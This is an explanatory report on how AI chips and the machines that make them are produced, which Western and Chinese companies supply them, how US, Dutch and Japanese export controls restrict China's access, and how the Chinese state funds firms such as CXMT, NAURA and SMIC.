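# Chinese and Western Competition in AI Chip Supply: SiCarrier, Huawei and DeepSeek

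## How AI chips are made and who supplies the machines

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. The United States and its allies restrict the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Can China replace the foreign machines and chips it cannot buy? Do the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek show that China already has?

Machine makers sell equipment to factories ("fabs"), which turn silicon discs into processors and memory. Packaging plants join the two into a finished AI chip, and data centres use thousands of these chips to train AI models and run them for users. Five companies lead most of the market for chipmaking machines: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, ASML of the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The phrase "Western equipment makers" conventionally covers all five, including Tokyo Electron.

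### What an AI chip consists of

The word "chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the whole packaged device. An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 is a package whose main components are a logic die, which does the computation, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stores data and feeds it to the logic die. Both sit on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon that does no computing but carries thousands of fine copper connections between them.

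Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the largest practical logic die at about 850 square millimetres. Designers who want more computing power in one package therefore place several dies side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell generation has two large logic dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

HBM is fast because manufacturers stack ordinary memory (DRAM) dies, connect them with vertical wires through the silicon, and place the stack millimetres from the logic die. A rough comparison in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, by the Google engineers Ma and Patterson (2026), puts one stack of the newest generation at about 1,600 gigabytes a second and a standard server memory module at 51. Stacking is difficult, and it gets harder with more dies.

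### From wafer to finished chip

A chip is first designed for a particular process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes have names such as "7 nm" and "5 nm", although these no longer give the size of any one feature. A newer node fits more transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) into the same area. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the think tank IAPS. The fab then receives the design files, and specialists turn them into photomasks, which work like stencils for light.

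The fab works on wafers, polished silicon discs usually 300 mm across, each holding many dies. Every wafer goes through the same cycle of steps many times.

The first step is deposition, in which a machine coats the wafer with a thin film of insulating, conducting or semiconducting material. The most precise variant, atomic layer deposition, builds the film one layer of atoms at a time. Applied Materials and Lam Research are the main suppliers of most deposition tools. The Japanese firms Tokyo Electron and Kokusai lead in furnace-like tools that treat wafers in tubes.

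Lithography then prints the pattern. A machine called a track, a market Tokyo Electron leads, spreads a light-sensitive coating (photoresist) over the wafer. A scanner shines ultraviolet light through the photomask, and its optics shrink the image onto the coating. The coating changes chemically where the light lands, so a developer can wash part of it away. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the lines can be. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use 193 nm light, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nm light. *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, Lin's survey of the industry's chokepoints, notes that ASML is the only company that sells EUV scanners. Nikon of Japan competes with ASML in DUV. Fabs without EUV can still make finer lines than a DUV scanner prints in one exposure by repeating exposure, etching or deposition steps for a single layer. This technique, called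 multiple patterning, takes more time and lowers yield.

Etching carves the printed pattern into the film underneath. Dry etching, which uses reactive gases, makes finer details than wet etching, which uses chemical baths. Lam Research, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron dominate the market for dry etching tools. In some layers, the fab then fires charged atoms into the exposed silicon to change how well it conducts electricity. US firms are the main suppliers of machines for this step, called ion implantation.

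Other machines strip off the leftover photoresist and clean the wafer. The Japanese companies Tokyo Electron and Screen are strong in this market. Polishing machines, a market led by Applied Materials, use a chemical slurry to grind the surface flat for the next layer. Between steps, inspection and measurement tools detect defects and check that each layer lines up with the one below. KLA leads the market for these tools. Without them, a fab would find a mistake only weeks later, after spending money on all the steps that followed it.

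The cycle first forms the transistors and then the layers of metal wiring that connect them. Chips have dozens of layers. The whole process takes thousands of steps and more than three months, according to *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, a guide published by ASML (Li, 2023). Small error rates compound over that many steps. If each of 500 steps ruins one die in a thousand, about 61% of the dies survive, but if each ruins one in a hundred, fewer than 1% do. Fabs therefore hesitate to replace a proven machine with a new one that has almost the same specifications, because a slightly higher error rate can sharply reduce the yield, the share of dies that work.

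After the last layer, a plant tests the dies and saws the wafer apart. AI chips then go through advanced packaging, in which the plant mounts the good logic dies and the HBM stacks on the interposer, joins the thousands of connections and tests the finished package. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, calls its version of this process CoWoS. A failure at this stage is expensive because it can waste both good logic dies and good memory.

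US suppliers took about 60% of world sales in each of deposition, dry etching and polishing tools in 2024, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Holland High Tech's *Roadmap for Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment 2024-2027* (2024) gives four examples of steps where only one company can provide the most advanced technology: ASML in lithography, the Dutch firm ASM in atomic layer deposition, KLA in inspection and Tokyo Electron in tracks.

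### The Chinese companies

China has at least one company in every part of this chain.

| Role | Chinese companies | Leading foreign companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | SiCarrier, NAURA, AMEC, Piotech, SMEE | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML, Tokyo Electron |
| Processor wafers | SMIC | TSMC |
| Memory, including HBM | CXMT | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| AI chip design | Huawei, Cambricon | Nvidia, AMD, Google |
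| AI models | DeepSeek | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |

NAURA is the largest of the machine makers, according to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Chipmaking Equipment Quality Standard to Boost Industry Competitiveness*. It also has the broadest established business, with etching, deposition and photoresist-stripping tools. AMEC is mainly an etching company that has recently entered deposition. Piotech specialises in chemical vapour deposition, which grows films from reacting gases. SMEE makes lithography machines, but it is established only in a type that prints older generations of chips. SiCarrier, a state-backed company in Shenzhen, is a newer entrant working on several kinds of machine at once.

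SMIC is China's leading foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. CXMT is the country's largest memory maker and only recently began expanding into HBM. Huawei designs the Ascend AI chips and relies heavily on SMIC to make them. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) ranks Huawei first among Chinese AI chip designers and Cambricon second. DeepSeek is a customer and makes no chips itself. Its models are the best-known evidence of what Chinese developers can do with the hardware they can get.

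Huawei has a larger role than the table shows. The German research institute MERICS describes Huawei as the central force in the Chinese state's effort to develop homegrown chips since the United States sanctioned the company in 2019. American Affairs, a US policy journal, reports that Huawei has significant influence over inputs and technologies across the supply chain, and that other companies in the sector are wary of it. SMIC, for example, has come under pressure to make Huawei's most advanced designs by pushing its existing foreign machines to their limits.

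### Training and inference

A buyer's requirements for an AI chip depend on how it will be used. A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The developer first pre-trains the model on trillions of tokens of text. In post-training, the developer then tunes it with selected examples, or lets it attempt tasks and reinforces successful attempts. Inference is the process of running the finished model for users.

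A simple rule gives the size of a pre-training run:

training computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter per token comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). In the forward pass, when the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which finds how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many operations, or four more per parameter. By this estimate, training Meta's Llama 3 70B, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need about 18 days. An H100 at that speed has a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of roughly 40%, meaning that roughly 40% of its peak arithmetic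 speed for 16-bit numbers goes into the model's own calculations.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, from the French company Mistral, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses 12.9 billion per token. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) treats six operations per active parameter as the widely adopted estimate of the computation needed to train such models on each token. By that estimate, training Mixtral takes about 77 billion operations per token, instead of the 280 billion it would take if every parameter were active. This reduces only the arithmetic, since the chips must still hold all the parameters in memory.

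The rule is approximate. Kaplan and colleagues left out the computation that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, which was small for the short passages they used but is larger for long ones. The rule also covers only a single run, not the experiments and failed attempts that come before it.

Training speed is limited mainly by how fast the chips can do arithmetic. They process many tokens in parallel, so they can use each parameter thousands of times once they have fetched it from memory. Large runs are also limited by communication, because tens of thousands of chips must keep exchanging results and sit idle while they wait.

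Inference has two phases. First, during prefill, the model processes all the tokens in the user's prompt at once, and the work resembles training. Then, during decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, with each token depending on the one before. For a single user, the chip has to read every active parameter from memory for each new token.

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a task performs per byte it reads from memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) compares this with the chip's ratio of peak arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth. If a task's intensity is below that ratio, memory bandwidth limits its speed; if it is above, arithmetic speed does. For example, a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and reads 4 terabytes a second has a ratio of 250 operations per byte. Suppose it can hold all of Llama 3 70B, whose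 parameters fill 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. For each token of an answer, reading the parameters takes 35 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.14 milliseconds. Doubling the bandwidth would therefore make the chip write the answer about twice as fast, while increasing the arithmetic speed tenfold would hardly help.

Operators reduce this problem by serving many users together, so that the chip reads the parameters once to produce a token for each user. *SPAD* (2025), which proposes separate chips for prefill and decode, found through modelling that decode can become limited by arithmetic too when batches are large enough. The chip must also read the key-value cache, the working data the model stores for each conversation. Batching helps less with this because every user has their own cache. For Llama 3 70B, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of about 43 gigabytes for one conversation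 of 128,000 tokens. Reasoning models spend more of their time in decode because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) finds that this makes them more constrained by memory bandwidth.

A shortage of advanced logic dies hurts training most, while a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) most hurts serving long answers to many users. Post-training by trial and error needs both components, because the model has to generate its attempts before the developer can train on them.

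### Why one weak link limits the chain

A chip package can't be finished without all of its parts, so a shortage of one part limits output. If a design uses two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, a million good dies are enough for 500,000 chips. But a plant with only 2.4 million stacks can finish just 300,000, leaving 400,000 logic dies unused. More wafers from the foundry would not raise output until the memory supply grew.

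Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Memory and packaging held back their production. For China, CEIAS identifies lithography machines and memory production as the hard bottlenecks.

The same logic applies inside a fab, where a wafer that cannot go through one step cannot be finished. A company can usually get around a missing part, though, by drawing on stockpiles, importing it, smuggling it, or using a more expensive method, as SMIC does when it uses multiple patterning in place of EUV. These workarounds keep chips coming for a while, but they make it harder to tell from the finished product what China can make unaided. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) reported that Chinese-made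 machines were about 35% of those installed at fabs in China in 2025. That average can mislead, because a fab with Chinese etchers and deposition tools still cannot print an advanced chip without a suitable scanner.

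## What the export controls block and what they leave open

The controls deny China finished AI chips, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), chipmaking machines and their maintenance, chips that foreign foundries make to Chinese designs, and, since November 2026, large-scale use of AI chips in other countries. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the American rules. Most of them require the seller to apply for a licence, which BIS reviews under a published policy, rather than banning the sale outright. For the most advanced goods bound for China, that policy has usually been a presumption of denial, which in practice stops the sale.

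BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names organizations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. Huawei has been on it since 2019 and SMIC since 2020.

### How US law reaches foreign goods

Most of the goods in question are made outside the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's dies in Taiwan, SK Hynix and Samsung make HBM in South Korea, and ASML builds its scanners in the Netherlands. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that US controls apply to a foreign-made item if more than a minimal share of it comes from the United States, which is one way the controls can cover these goods.

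The other route, the foreign direct product rule, depends on how the item was made. BIS claims authority over a foreign product going to a buyer or country that the rule names if specified US technology or software went into making it, or if the factory's essential machines derive from that technology. Almost every advanced fab uses machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA, so the rule can apply to almost every advanced chip.

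BIS expanded the foreign direct product rule in 2020 to stop foundries from using US equipment to make chips for Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In October 2022 it applied the same method to advanced AI chips for all of China. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the rule to chipmaking machines. A foreign machine can fall under US law because it contains a single chip made with US technology. But the rule exempts machines exported from the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries, so ASML and Tokyo Electron are mainly subject to their own governments' export controls. Congress is now trying to change the exemption.

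### Finished AI chips

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The rule of October 7, 2022 covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia then sold the A800 and H800 in China, with links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second but arithmetic speed unchanged. In October 2023, BIS dropped the link speed test and added a measure of performance density, the TPP per square millimetre of die, so that buyers could not get the same computing power from a larger number of small chips. The lowest tier of the new rule starts at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's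 next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9.

| Nvidia chip | Main difference | TPP | US restriction began | Licence policy for China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Standard model | 5,000 | October 2022 | Case by case |
| H100 | Standard model | 15,800 | October 2022 | Case by case |
| A800 | Slower links than the A100 | 5,000 | October 2023 | Case by case |
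| H800 | Slower links than the H100 | 15,800 | October 2023 | Case by case |
| H20 | Much less arithmetic than the H100, faster memory | 2,370 | April 2025 | Case by case |
| H200 | Larger and faster memory than the H100 | 15,800 | At launch | Case by case |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Newer generation | 36,000 | At launch | Presumption of denial |

The H20 exposed a weakness in this way of measuring chips. The thresholds limit arithmetic speed, but memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a chip generates an answer. The H20 reads about 4 terabytes a second from memory and the H100 about 3.35, so the H20 can generate answers faster. In April 2025, BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government approved sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in August 2025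 on condition that it received 15% of the proceeds. Chinese officials then raised security concerns about the H20.

President Trump went further in December 2025 and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200. A BIS rule of January 15, 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so they enter the United States as imports, and the government collects a 25% tariff when they arrive. The Congressional Research Service considers the legal basis debatable, since the export control statute forbids fees in connection with licences and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. But the companies that pay the tariff have little reason to sue, because they could lose the licences if they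 won.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, estimated that the change could shrink the performance gap between blocked and permitted chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The estimate compares specifications and depends on China receiving the chips. A Commerce official told Congress on February 24, 2026 that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The policy still stood in early December, when Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described H200 sales to China as allowed case by case.

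### High-bandwidth memory

Until December 2024, Chinese companies could buy HBM freely and place it beside their own logic dies. A rule BIS issued on December 2 that year requires a licence for memory stacks that move more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which included every stack then in production. It applies to SK Hynix and Samsung as well as Micron, through the foreign direct product rule. The licence requirement remains in force, and the Congressional Research Service reports that China has pressed the United States to relax it.

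Sellers had until December 31, 2024 to comply, and Chinese buyers, including Huawei, had already built up stocks. The rule also doesn't cover HBM already packaged with a processor. Such packages fall under the rules for finished chips, so HBM can legally enter China in the H20 when BIS licenses the chip.

### Chipmaking machines

The October 2022 rule classed a fab as advanced if it made logic chips of the 16/14 nm generation or newer with three-dimensional transistors, DRAM with a half-pitch (half the spacing between repeated lines) of 18 nm or less, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. Sellers need a licence to send any US goods to such a fab in China. American citizens and residents also need a licence to work at or support one. US equipment makers pulled their engineers out of several Chinese fabs within days of the rule.

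BIS added more machines to its list in October 2023. The December 2024 rules added controls on 24 more types of machine and three types of software, and put 140 organizations on the Entity List, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). SiCarrier, NAURA and Piotech were among the 140. BIS also extended its reach over foreign-made goods for 16 organizations, nine of them new to the Entity List.

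The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV scanner to China. Since September 1, 2023 it has also required licences for some deposition tools and for ASML's better immersion scanners, the NXT:2000i and later models. Immersion scanners are DUV machines that hold water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. On September 7, 2024 the government added two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which the United States had claimed the right to control a year before. It added more measuring and inspection equipment on April 1, 2025.

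Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment on July 23, 2023. Eleven are for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. Neither country's rule names China, and each government decides applications itself. Neither government copied the American restriction on support by citizens, which matters for servicing machines already in China.

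### Chips from foreign foundries

A Chinese company could get around the shortage of chipmaking machines at home by sending its designs to TSMC. The 2020 rule barred Huawei from doing this, and the October 2022 rule barred other Chinese companies from doing it for chips above the performance thresholds. But a foundry sees a design file and a customer's name, and may not know who will use the die. TSMC made large numbers of dies for the Chinese designer Sophgo, and they matched the dies in Huawei's Ascend processors.

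In January 2025, BIS responded with a rule that requires foundries to presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below is a restricted data-centre chip. The customer can overcome the presumption if, for example, it is a BIS-approved designer or a trusted packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. In November 2026, BIS narrowed these options for designers without BIS approval, depending on where they or their parent companies are based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese company can still order less powerful chips from Taiwan.

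The controls also leave most chip design software available to Chinese buyers. BIS told the software's makers in 2025 that they needed licences for sales to China, then withdrew the requirement that July after China agreed to resume exports of rare earth magnets to US companies.

### Remote use of chips abroad

Export controls traditionally apply to goods. A Chinese developer that rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia received no goods, and no general rule prohibited the rental. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing and restricted this kind of access, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

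The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule still controls hardware. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers a later change of use, even if the chips never move.

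"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 760 H100s. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network, so a Chinese company could in principle rent smaller amounts at sites that do not share work. Data centres that exceeded the threshold before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-based buyers, and it formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS is taking public comments until January 19, 2027, so the details may still change.

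### Affiliates of listed companies

The Entity List applies only to the legal entities it names, so a listed company can buy through an unlisted subsidiary. On September 30, 2025, BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed firms. After a trade truce with China, BIS suspended the rule for one year, starting November 10, 2025.

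BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the rule's suspension from November 9, 2026 to January 10, 2027. The rule will return on that date unless BIS acts again.

### The defence bill of December 2026

Three export control bills are now part of the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), whose text came out on December 8. The AI Overwatch Act deals with chip sales, the Chip Security Act with smuggling, and the Match Act with machines. None of the three was law on December 9. In *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), The Business Times expected Congress to pass the defence bill within days, after senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the diversion of chips to China.

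*美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper 부산일보, gives the main terms. BIS would have to refuse every licence for chips above a set performance level, which would keep Nvidia's Blackwell generation out of China for at least 18 months. Less powerful controlled chips could still be exported to China, but shipments of a chip there could not exceed half of what its maker supplies to US customers. Commerce would also have to show Congress each licence at least 15 days before approving it. AI chips for data centres abroad would need a security feature that helps detect diversion.

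The machines the bill names are ASML's immersion DUV scanners and advanced bonding equipment, which joins stacked dies. The Commerce Department would have 150 days after enactment to write the rules. If allies did not adopt matching controls, the United States would apply its own controls to their machines. Existing fabs in China owned by companies from outside the countries of concern, such as Samsung and SK Hynix, would be exempt.

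The Dutch government opposes the bill because it wants to decide for itself what ASML may export. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the Dutch trade minister was due in Washington that week to lobby against the bill, and that a Democratic senator had suggested the machine provisions might slip to 2027. Hours later, the bill's text appeared with those provisions included. They are weaker than in the original proposal, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official cited by 부산일보.

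### Gaps in the controls on machines and parts

China has kept buying foreign chipmaking machines on a very large scale. The House Select Committee on China found in its October 2025 report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*, that Chinese customers bought about $38 billion of equipment in 2024 from Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron. That was 66% more than in 2022 and about 39% of the five companies' combined sales. Most of these purchases were legal, and many of the machines went to fabs that make older chips for cars and appliances. The total therefore measures how much of the market stayed open, but it is a poor measure of how much advanced capacity China gained.

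China bought some machines early to get them before export controls took effect. Governments often discuss a control for months before announcing it, then allow time to comply. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, when the first Dutch licence requirement took effect, and reached 49% in the first half of 2024. ASML attributed much of the rise to old Chinese orders that it had been unable to fill while other customers were taking its machines. Whatever the reason for the rise, controls on new sales do not affect the machines already delivered to China.

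The NXT:1980i, which remained on sale, aligns successive layers less precisely than newer scanners, but it uses the same wavelength, and with multiple patterning a fab can use it to make chips well beyond the generation it usually serves. For a year after the first Dutch rule, ASML could ship it to China without a Dutch licence. Since September 2024 the Dutch government has decided case by case whether to license those shipments, while less capable DUV machines need no licence. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that a full ban on selling and servicing would put up to $9 billion in sales at risk, which indicates how much of ASML's Chinese business the present rules allow.

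Another gap is that the US rules define a fab by building. They apply to the one where advanced production takes place, so a company can order machines for a neighbouring building that officially makes older chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported in October 2024 that an enclosed bridge for carrying wafers connected a restricted SMIC building in Shanghai to an unrestricted one. Such a bridge lets SMIC send a wafer next door for a step on a machine that the seller could not have delivered to the restricted building. SemiAnalysis relied on the site's layout, which shows that SMIC could do this but not how often it does.

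Restricted companies can also rely on other companies that are not on the Entity List. Some experts told the Congressional Research Service that Huawei had its Ascend chips made at fabs that BIS knew about but had not listed. CXMT, China's main hope for domestic HBM, was also not on the list in September 2025 and could buy American machines. It reportedly recalculated the dimensions of its memory chips so that they fell outside the October 2022 limits. In September 2025, BIS listed several Chinese companies that it accused of supplying controlled equipment to SMIC.

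Western companies have broken the rules as well. Applied Materials sent ion implantation machines to SMIC through its South Korean subsidiary after SMIC had joined the Entity List. In February 2026 it agreed to pay about $252 million to settle the case, which involved about $126 million of equipment. Cases like this take years, and the seller's liability often depends on what it knew. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) says that Nvidia is not responsible for what happens to its chips after a distributor resells them unless it knew of a plan to divert them. The paper also describes BIS as short of money and working with outdated technology. The administration has asked for $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, which the paper says would still not close the gap.

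Components are harder to control than complete machines because many of the vacuum pumps, valves, gas controllers and power supplies in an etching or deposition tool also have uses in other industries. US rules require a licence for listed items that a seller knows will go into Chinese chipmaking machines, and for almost anything sent to a toolmaker on the Entity List. The rules are less strict for ordinary parts sent to unlisted toolmakers, and suppliers in Japan and Europe follow their own countries' rules. Until December 2024, when BIS removed it from a programme for trusted buyers, the Chinese etching company AMEC could import controlled goods without individual licences. The House committee's report recommended wider controls on components. In February 2026, two committee chairmen again urged the State and Commerce Departments to close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment, according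 to Business Standard's *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026).

Installed machines also need constant upkeep. A scanner drifts out of alignment, its light source and optics wear, and its software needs updates. American engineers may not do this work at advanced Chinese fabs without a licence, but ASML can still service many of its machines in China with staff who are not American. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Match Act, as it stood in November 2026, would have cut off repairs, software updates and training for machines already in Chinese factories. 부산일보's summary of the December text lists the machines that Chinese fabs could no longer buy but does not mention servicing. Servicing may matter more than new sales for China's present output, because a fab that cannot get parts or calibration loses yield and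 working hours on the scanners it already owns.

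## How the Chinese state funds suppliers and secures their customers

Chinese fabs can still legally buy many foreign machines, and AI companies prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them. Chinese suppliers therefore need help winning customers as well as raising money. The state invests in suppliers, lowers their taxes and helps them list on the stock market, while officials press fabs and AI companies to buy Chinese products.

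### The Big Fund

The main national investor is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the "Big Fund"). It buys shares in chip companies, usually minority stakes. The companies pay no interest on this money and never have to repay it, which suits a toolmaker that may work for years on a machine before selling one. The fund recovers its money only if it can later sell the shares at a good price.

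| Phase | Year | Registered capital | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan | Building fabs |
| II | 2019 | 204 billion yuan | Fabs, with much more for equipment makers |
| III | 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | Remaining bottlenecks, especially equipment and lithography |

The fund sizes, from The Star's *China sets up third fund with US$47.5bil to boost semiconductor sector* (2024), are the amounts shareholders have committed to pay in, not the amounts the fund has spent. CSET found that most of the state's investment in equipment makers came through the second phase, and Chinese analysts expect equipment to remain a priority in the third.

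The finance ministry is the largest shareholder in the third phase, with about 17%. Six state-owned banks together hold 33%, and companies owned by local governments hold another 28%, according to the broker CITIC Securities. China Daily (2024) put the banks' share at 114 billion yuan.

The fund often owns part of both a supplier and its potential customer. In March 2026 it was the largest shareholder in the deposition company Piotech, with 16.5%. In June it also became the third-largest shareholder in SMIC (Cao, 2026, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). It exchanged its earlier investment in SMIC's Beijing subsidiary for shares in the parent company.

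### City funds, insurers and tax relief

Cities invest through "funds of funds", which put public money into smaller funds that choose the companies. In January 2026 Shanghai selected 17 of these smaller funds, including four for chips and six for AI. The city planned to contribute 4.71 billion yuan of their combined 22.89 billion, about a fifth, and other investors would supply the rest, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026).

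The state also directs long-term savings into chips. The state insurer China Life planned to put 4.999 billion yuan into a 5 billion yuan chip fund, according to Li (2026) in *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*.

Some funds bring suppliers and their customers together as investors. In June 2026, CXMT led the creation of a 3.91 billion yuan fund for research that takes too long to interest ordinary venture investors. Anadolu Agency's *Çinli şirketler, çip sektöründe uzun vadeli yatırım için özel sermaye fonu kurdu* reports that a CXMT subsidiary owns 30% of the fund, a Shanghai city fund 20%, an Alibaba affiliate 10.2% and the etching-equipment maker AMEC 7.7%. Alibaba buys memory for its data centres, and CXMT buys machines for its fabs.

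Tax relief helps companies that already make money. Under national rules from 2020, a fab that makes chips at 28 nm or below and plans to operate for more than 15 years qualifies for a ten-year exemption from the 25% corporate income tax. Toolmakers pay nothing for two years and half the standard rate for the next three. The exemptions start in a company's first profitable year, so the state uses share purchases and direct grants to cover early losses.

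### CXMT's stock-market listing

CXMT relied on state shareholders through years of losses before it turned to the stock market. It lost 16.3 billion yuan in 2023 and 7.1 billion in 2024, then made 1.9 billion in 2025 as AI demand pushed up memory prices, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker CXMT Is Cleared for Chinese Mainland's Biggest IPO in Four Years* (2026). Its profit exceeded 33 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026.

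CXMT listed on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies, on July 27, 2026. It was the first to do so under a pilot scheme in which the regulator reviews an application before the company publishes it. CXMT sold shares at 8.66 yuan each and raised 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion), with an option to raise up to 66.6 billion yuan. The previous record for a Chinese chip company was SMIC's 2020 listing, which raised 53.2 billion yuan.

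The shares closed the first day at 49 yuan, which valued CXMT at about 3.28 trillion yuan and made it the most valuable company on the mainland market. CXMT had already sold the new shares at 8.66 yuan, so the rise benefited its existing shareholders but brought the company no extra money. State-owned investors held 36.29% before the listing, according to *Explainer-What is CXMT and how did it become China's DRAM champion?* (Baptista, 2026). If they bought none of the new shares, their stake fell to about 33%, worth roughly 1.07 trillion yuan at the closing price. By comparison, all three phases of the Big Fund have a combined registered capital of about 687 billion yuan.

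That gain is mostly unrealized. Only 6.73% of CXMT's shares could trade freely, according to *Chipmaker CXMT vaults to top of China’s valuation with 466% surge*, so a small amount of buying could move the price a long way. A listing lets state investors eventually sell their shares and put the money into younger companies, but it also competes with those companies for investors. Liu (2026) reported in *CXMT surges 472% on debut to become most valuable mainland China-listed firm* that the securities regulator held meetings before the sale about fears that CXMT would draw money away from other technology shares.

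Most of the spending that CXMT's prospectus specifies is for wafer production lines and better processes for ordinary DRAM, and none is specifically for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese memory maker CXMT posts blistering 466% leap in Shanghai IPO* (2026). CXMT told the state newspaper Global Times that the investment would also support Chinese suppliers of equipment, materials and components. How much they receive depends partly on whether the US government adds CXMT to its Entity List, because until then CXMT can spend part of the money on American machines. Baptista noted in July that a US committee had approved the listing but that the government had not yet made it.

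### State-owned, state-invested and private companies

"State-backed" can describe very different companies. A government body controls a state-owned company. In a state-invested company, public bodies hold large stakes but none has sole control. Founders or employees control a private company, even if the state owns a few shares.

| Type | Main companies | Ownership |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned | NAURA, SMEE, SiCarrier | Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen city bodies, respectively |
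| State-invested | SMIC, CXMT, AMEC, Piotech | The Big Fund and other public investors hold shares in each |
| Private | Huawei, Cambricon, DeepSeek | Huawei says its employees own it; founders control the other two |

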